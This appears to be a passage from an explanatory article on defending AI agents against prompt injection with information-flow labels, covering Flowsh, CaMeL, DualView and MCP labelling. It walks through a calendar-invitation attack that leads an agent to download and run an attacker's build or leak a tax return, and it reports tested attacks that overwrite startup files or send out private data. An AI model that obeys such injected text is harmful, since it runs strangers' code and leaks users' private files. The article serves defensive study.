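
- The integrity rule permits a consequential action, such as running a command, only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted.
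- The confidentiality rule permits sending data only if every recipient is on its list of readers.

An ordinary program compares the labels, so the rules hold even if an attacker words an instruction persuasively enough to fool the model completely.

A strict confidentiality rule would stop the agent from sending a private report to a new customer, even if the user asked it to. Some systems therefore let data out if either rule is satisfied. The user can then share their own documents through the agent, but a stranger's text can't cause it to share them. However, in a fully trusted session, the model could mistakenly send the report to the wrong customer, which the strict confidentiality rule would have prevented.

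### The calendar attack with labels

Suppose a host applies the integrity rule to every shell command, and the user makes the request from LayerX's demonstration. The middle columns show the label on the model's whole context at each step:

| Step | Integrity | Permitted readers | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks the model to check the calendar and "take care of it" | Trusted | Anyone | Passes the request to the model |
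| The model requests the latest events | Trusted | Anyone | Allows the call |
| The outsider's event arrives | Untrusted | User and sender | Updates the label |
| The model requests the download | Untrusted | User and sender | Stops the command and asks for approval |

The host stops the command because an outsider's text was in the context when the model requested it, so the host doesn't have to recognise the event as malicious.

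If the event had contained a request for the user's tax return instead, reading that file would have left the user as the only permitted reader. Sending the contents to the attacker would then have broken both rules.

The proposal to tighten approvals in a tainted session, described earlier, would also have interrupted this attack. Information-flow control adds the list of readers and can keep a label on data that the agent saves for later.

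### An honest request that gets stopped

Suppose a supplier has invited the user to a call, and the user asks, "When does my call with the supplier start? Run the project's tests before then." The model reads the invitation, which makes the context untrusted. When the model then requests the test command, the host stops it, even though the user asked for the tests and the supplier wrote only a time and a greeting.

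The host cannot reliably tell whether the command came from the user's sentence or the supplier's. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), tracing labels through a language model is an open problem, and for now the only safe assumption is that every input influenced the output. If the model had run the tests before opening the calendar, the same work would have needed no approval.

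The confidentiality rule has a similar drawback. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both, any reply it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco anything without approval. This would prevent a leak, as Microsoft says, if the reply contained the figures, but the host would also block a reply that said only "Thanks, I'll get back to you on Friday."

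These stops accumulate over a long session because the label only gets stricter. In Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), an agent that has read one untrusted bug report stays untrusted for the rest of its run unless the developer removes the report from its context.

### Why a shell is harder to control than an email tool

A call to an email tool includes the recipients and the message, so the host can check both against the labels before anything is sent. One of Microsoft's sample policies, for posting to a Teams chat channel, first looks up the channel's members. If some of them aren't permitted readers and the context is untrusted, the user sees a prompt that identifies those members.

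A shell command gives the host much less to check. The build command in LayerX's attack doesn't show which files it will open or which servers it will contact, because that depends on the attacker's build file. And if the command uploads the tax return straight from the disk, the label on the model's context won't show that the file was read.

A cautious host could treat the output of every command as both untrusted and private, and ask for approval each time. Kim and colleagues tested this approach on Terminal-Bench, a set of demanding command-line tasks. It required 9.4 approvals per completed task, hardly better than ordinary prompting.

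### How Flowsh follows a command

Flowsh, the shell that Kim and colleagues developed at Microsoft, observes what a command does instead of trying to predict it. Each command starts with the label of the model's context. A monitor in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, then records every file that the command or any program it starts opens. All network traffic passes through a proxy, which records every site contacted. Flowsh combines the labels as it goes:

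command's label = context ⊔ files opened ⊔ sites contacted

The symbol ⊔ means combining labels as described above. Flowsh also includes the labels of any stored values that the model passes to the command.

Flowsh keeps a command's file changes in a separate layer, where the command can use them but the rest of the computer can't. When the command finishes, Flowsh applies the changes if its rules allow all of them. Otherwise the user accepts or rejects the whole set, because applying only some of the changes could leave the files inconsistent. For example, a command might rename a file and update a configuration file that refers to it. Keeping only the rename would break the program that uses that configuration.

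The proxy must check each network request when the command makes it, so it compares the request against the files and sites recorded so far and refuses it if it breaks the rules. Even fetching a page counts as sending data. The command continues after a refusal, and the agent can ask the user to approve that destination before trying again.

Flowsh stores each file's label in the file system. If a command saves a stranger's text in a shared folder, any later command that reads the file inherits its untrusted label, even in a new conversation or after a restart. Text that the user copies from one conversation and pastes into another would presumably lose its label, because Flowsh tracks files and network traffic but not the clipboard.

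In the researchers' tests, a command labeled untrusted could still write to the project folder and a temporary folder, though not to protected files there, such as `.bashrc`. It could contact any site if it had handled only public data.

Under these settings, Flowsh should block LayerX's attack at the download. Only the user and the sender may read the event, so the context is untrusted and private, and the request can't be sent without approval. If a labelling mistake marked the event as public, the download and the build could both go ahead without a prompt. The attacker's program would then run on the user's computer and could change ordinary project files, but it would need approval to edit protected startup files or send out private documents it had read.

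### What the tests found

Kim and colleagues ran Flowsh with the model GPT-6.2 Sol on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench and on 17 office-style tasks of their own, such as planning a week from calendar entries and chat messages. They also built 19 attacks by hiding instructions in the emails, web pages and other material used in the office tasks. The model attempted every task three times in each setup.

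For comparison, they tested three fixed sandboxes and the cautious approach that asks about every command. In one round, a simulated user answered all approval requests correctly. In the other, nobody was available to approve anything. The table shows the office tasks:

| Setup | Completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Completed without approvals | Successful attacks without approvals |
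|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Approval for every command | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task than the lax sandbox, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals (0.4 instead of 9.7), and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower, at 67.8%.

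These ratios somewhat overstate Flowsh's advantage, because the lax sandbox with approvals on required approval for every shell command, even one that only read a file. Programmers who have given standing approval to common commands, or who use an automatic reviewer, already see far fewer prompts and would notice a smaller improvement. However, they give up a security guarantee for that convenience, as the lax sandbox without approvals shows.

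The most important security result is the one without approvals. In the first round, no attack succeeded in any setup. The strict sandbox blocked the attacks without asking for approval, but the other setups relied at least partly on the simulated user to refuse malicious actions, which real people often fail to do. In the second round, the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output as soon as the hostile text reached the model. Flowsh still blocked all 40 attacks, so its result doesn't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists injection.

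Every attack tested was of a type that Flowsh's rules specifically forbid. Eleven tried to overwrite a protected file that runs code later, and eight tried to send out private data. The rules would have allowed an attack that quietly introduced errors into ordinary project files, but the researchers didn't test one.

Flowsh's restrictions almost exclusively affected tasks that involved both untrusted and private data. Without approvals, it completed six of the 27 attempts at these tasks, compared with all 24 attempts at tasks that used only trusted data or only public data. With approvals available, it completed 21 of the 27, at about 2.5 approvals each. An agent that has a command tool and reads invitations from outsiders will often face such tasks. In one failed attempt, the agent took a meeting date from an email that the other guests weren't allowed to read, and it asked the user to confirm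 the date instead of sending the invitation.

In 39 of 45 attacks with approvals on, Flowsh's first approval request concerned the attack itself, so a user wouldn't already have clicked through a series of harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people make better decisions when a prompt describes a command's effects.

Flowsh also slows the agent down. A single command took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 second in the lax sandbox, and completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

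### Assumptions and limits

The guarantee depends on correct labels. Flowsh assigns one label to each website, so a maintainer's official notes on GitHub get the same label as a stranger's comment there. The tests treated package repositories as trusted, although almost anyone can publish to many of them. If a user asks for a package that turns out to be malicious, the repository's label won't cause Flowsh to restrict it.

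Flowsh also stops some safe actions because it tracks whole commands. Opening a file counts as reading all of it, and every input affects the label on every file the command changes. If a command writes a public report and then opens a private document, the report is labeled private too. Tracking individual values inside each program would be more precise, but it would require separate work for each programming language and could slow the programs down.

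Flowsh can't run some ordinary work because it ends every process when its command finishes. For example, an agent can't start a web server with one command and test it with the next. This limitation caused 21 of the 86 failures on Terminal-Bench. In 44 others, the lax sandbox had also failed the same task every time. The prototype runs only on Linux and doesn't support some kinds of network traffic.

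Flowsh also assumes that the computer outside its sandbox is safe. It monitors only the commands that the agent runs through it. It would not monitor commands run through a separate server such as Desktop Commander, so a user would have to replace that server with Flowsh to get the protection.

### Keeping a stranger's text away from the planner

Legitimate requests get blocked mainly because one untrusted message affects the label of everything the model does afterwards. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed avoiding this by using one model that plans the work and never reads untrusted text, and a second, quarantined model that reads the text but can't call any tools.

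CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this design. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. A separate interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. If the user asks for the start time of the supplier's call to go into a notes file, the program might look roughly like this:

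```python
events = list_events("today")
start = ask_quarantined_model("When does the supplier's call start?", events)
write_file("notes.txt", start)
```

The planning model finishes writing the program before anyone opens the invitation, so hostile text in the invitation can affect the value of `start` but can't add a line that downloads a repository.

The attacker may still do harm by changing a value. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) points out that a two-model design doesn't prevent this by itself. If a program takes an email address from the invitation and sends a report to it, the attacker only needs to supply the address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these labels before each tool call.

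*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of injection tests, with little loss in completed tasks. AgentDojo's tasks don't need a shell, as Kim and colleagues note, so the result provides little evidence about command tools. If a CaMeL program runs a build command, the interpreter can check the values passed to it but can't track the files that the build opens.

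CaMeL also fits poorly with the request in LayerX's demonstration, because the planning model can't write a program to "take care of" tasks it hasn't seen. This limitation would defeat the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from doing genuine tasks that the user had put in the calendar. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects the loss of usefulness to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, but better planning won't help when the plan depends on instructions in the untrusted text.

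DualView, from July 2026, extends the two-model design to files. SNU CompSec, a security group at Seoul National University, describes it in the announcement *DualView* as protection for personal agents that read files, run commands and save their work. An attacker's text can persist in saved files until the agent reads them again. DualView therefore keeps a second copy of such files for the agent, with placeholders in place of the untrusted text, while the user still sees the original. If the agent saves a stranger's message to its notes, it will find only a placeholder when it reopens them.

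Juhee Kim is the lead author of both DualView and Flowsh. Flowsh says that DualView lacks system-wide monitoring and doesn't enforce information-flow rules. The two could work together, with placeholders keeping hostile instructions away from the planning model and Flowsh checking the effects of that model's commands. Kim and her colleagues tested Flowsh on an agent that included a quarantined model. In one attack, the hostile text reached only the quarantined model, which had no access to a shell.

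### Who would supply the labels

An ordinary MCP server returns text with no label showing who wrote it or who may read it. Microsoft describes three ways to add one.

The server's developer can attach labels to each result, using a field that MCP reserves for extra information. GitHub's server now does this if the user turns the feature on. It marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. That is a reasonable starting point, but a customer's complaint would count as trusted if an employee copied it into a private repository. A calendar server could label each event separately and list its guests as the permitted readers.

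Labels don't protect anyone unless another program enforces them. GitHub's labelling code only defines the labels, and a separate service enforces the rules, according to the code's documentation on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages.

The second option is a gateway between the host and existing servers. Microsoft has published one, but someone must still describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that assigns the labels, and choose a policy. That would be an enormous job for the nearly 60,000 MCP servers that Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) report in *Unsafe by Flow*, and their study suggests that automating it would be difficult. A program can't trace data through a tool without finding where the tool's code begins, and of the 200 server projects they examined by hand, 44 registered their tools in a custom or mixed way or had no pattern that a quick review could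 identify.

The easiest option is to infer labels from the existing tool hints. A host could treat results from open-world tools as untrusted, and results from tools that require a login as private. The labels would be only as reliable as the hints, which many servers omit or could set incorrectly.

One host, GitHub Copilot's command-line version, has experimental support for this tracking, which users must switch on. It keeps a label for the model's context and enforces policies for selected tools on GitHub's server, but Microsoft says the feature does not yet support other MCP servers. Someone who connected a calendar and Desktop Commander could not rely on it to stop the attack LayerX described.

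Developers who build their own agents can use Microsoft's Agent Framework, which has included experimental information-flow control since May 2026. The framework treats a tool without a label as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the calendar tool, an outsider's invitation counts as trusted, and the integrity rule no longer stops the command. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted. That would be safer, but it would block more legitimate requests until someone had labelled every tool.

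GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents automatically on software projects, has the strictest default. It removes untrusted text before the model reads it, so the agent's later actions don't need extra approval. According to GitHub, the default setting for public repositories admits content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, along with code they have merged. An agent that sorts bug reports would miss those from newcomers, but a maintainer can configure the workflow to admit a report once someone adds an approval label.

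Private repositories have no such filter by default. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* adds that the system tracks private data but does not yet stop it from leaking. Each additional data source, such as a calendar, would need its own component to label the data.
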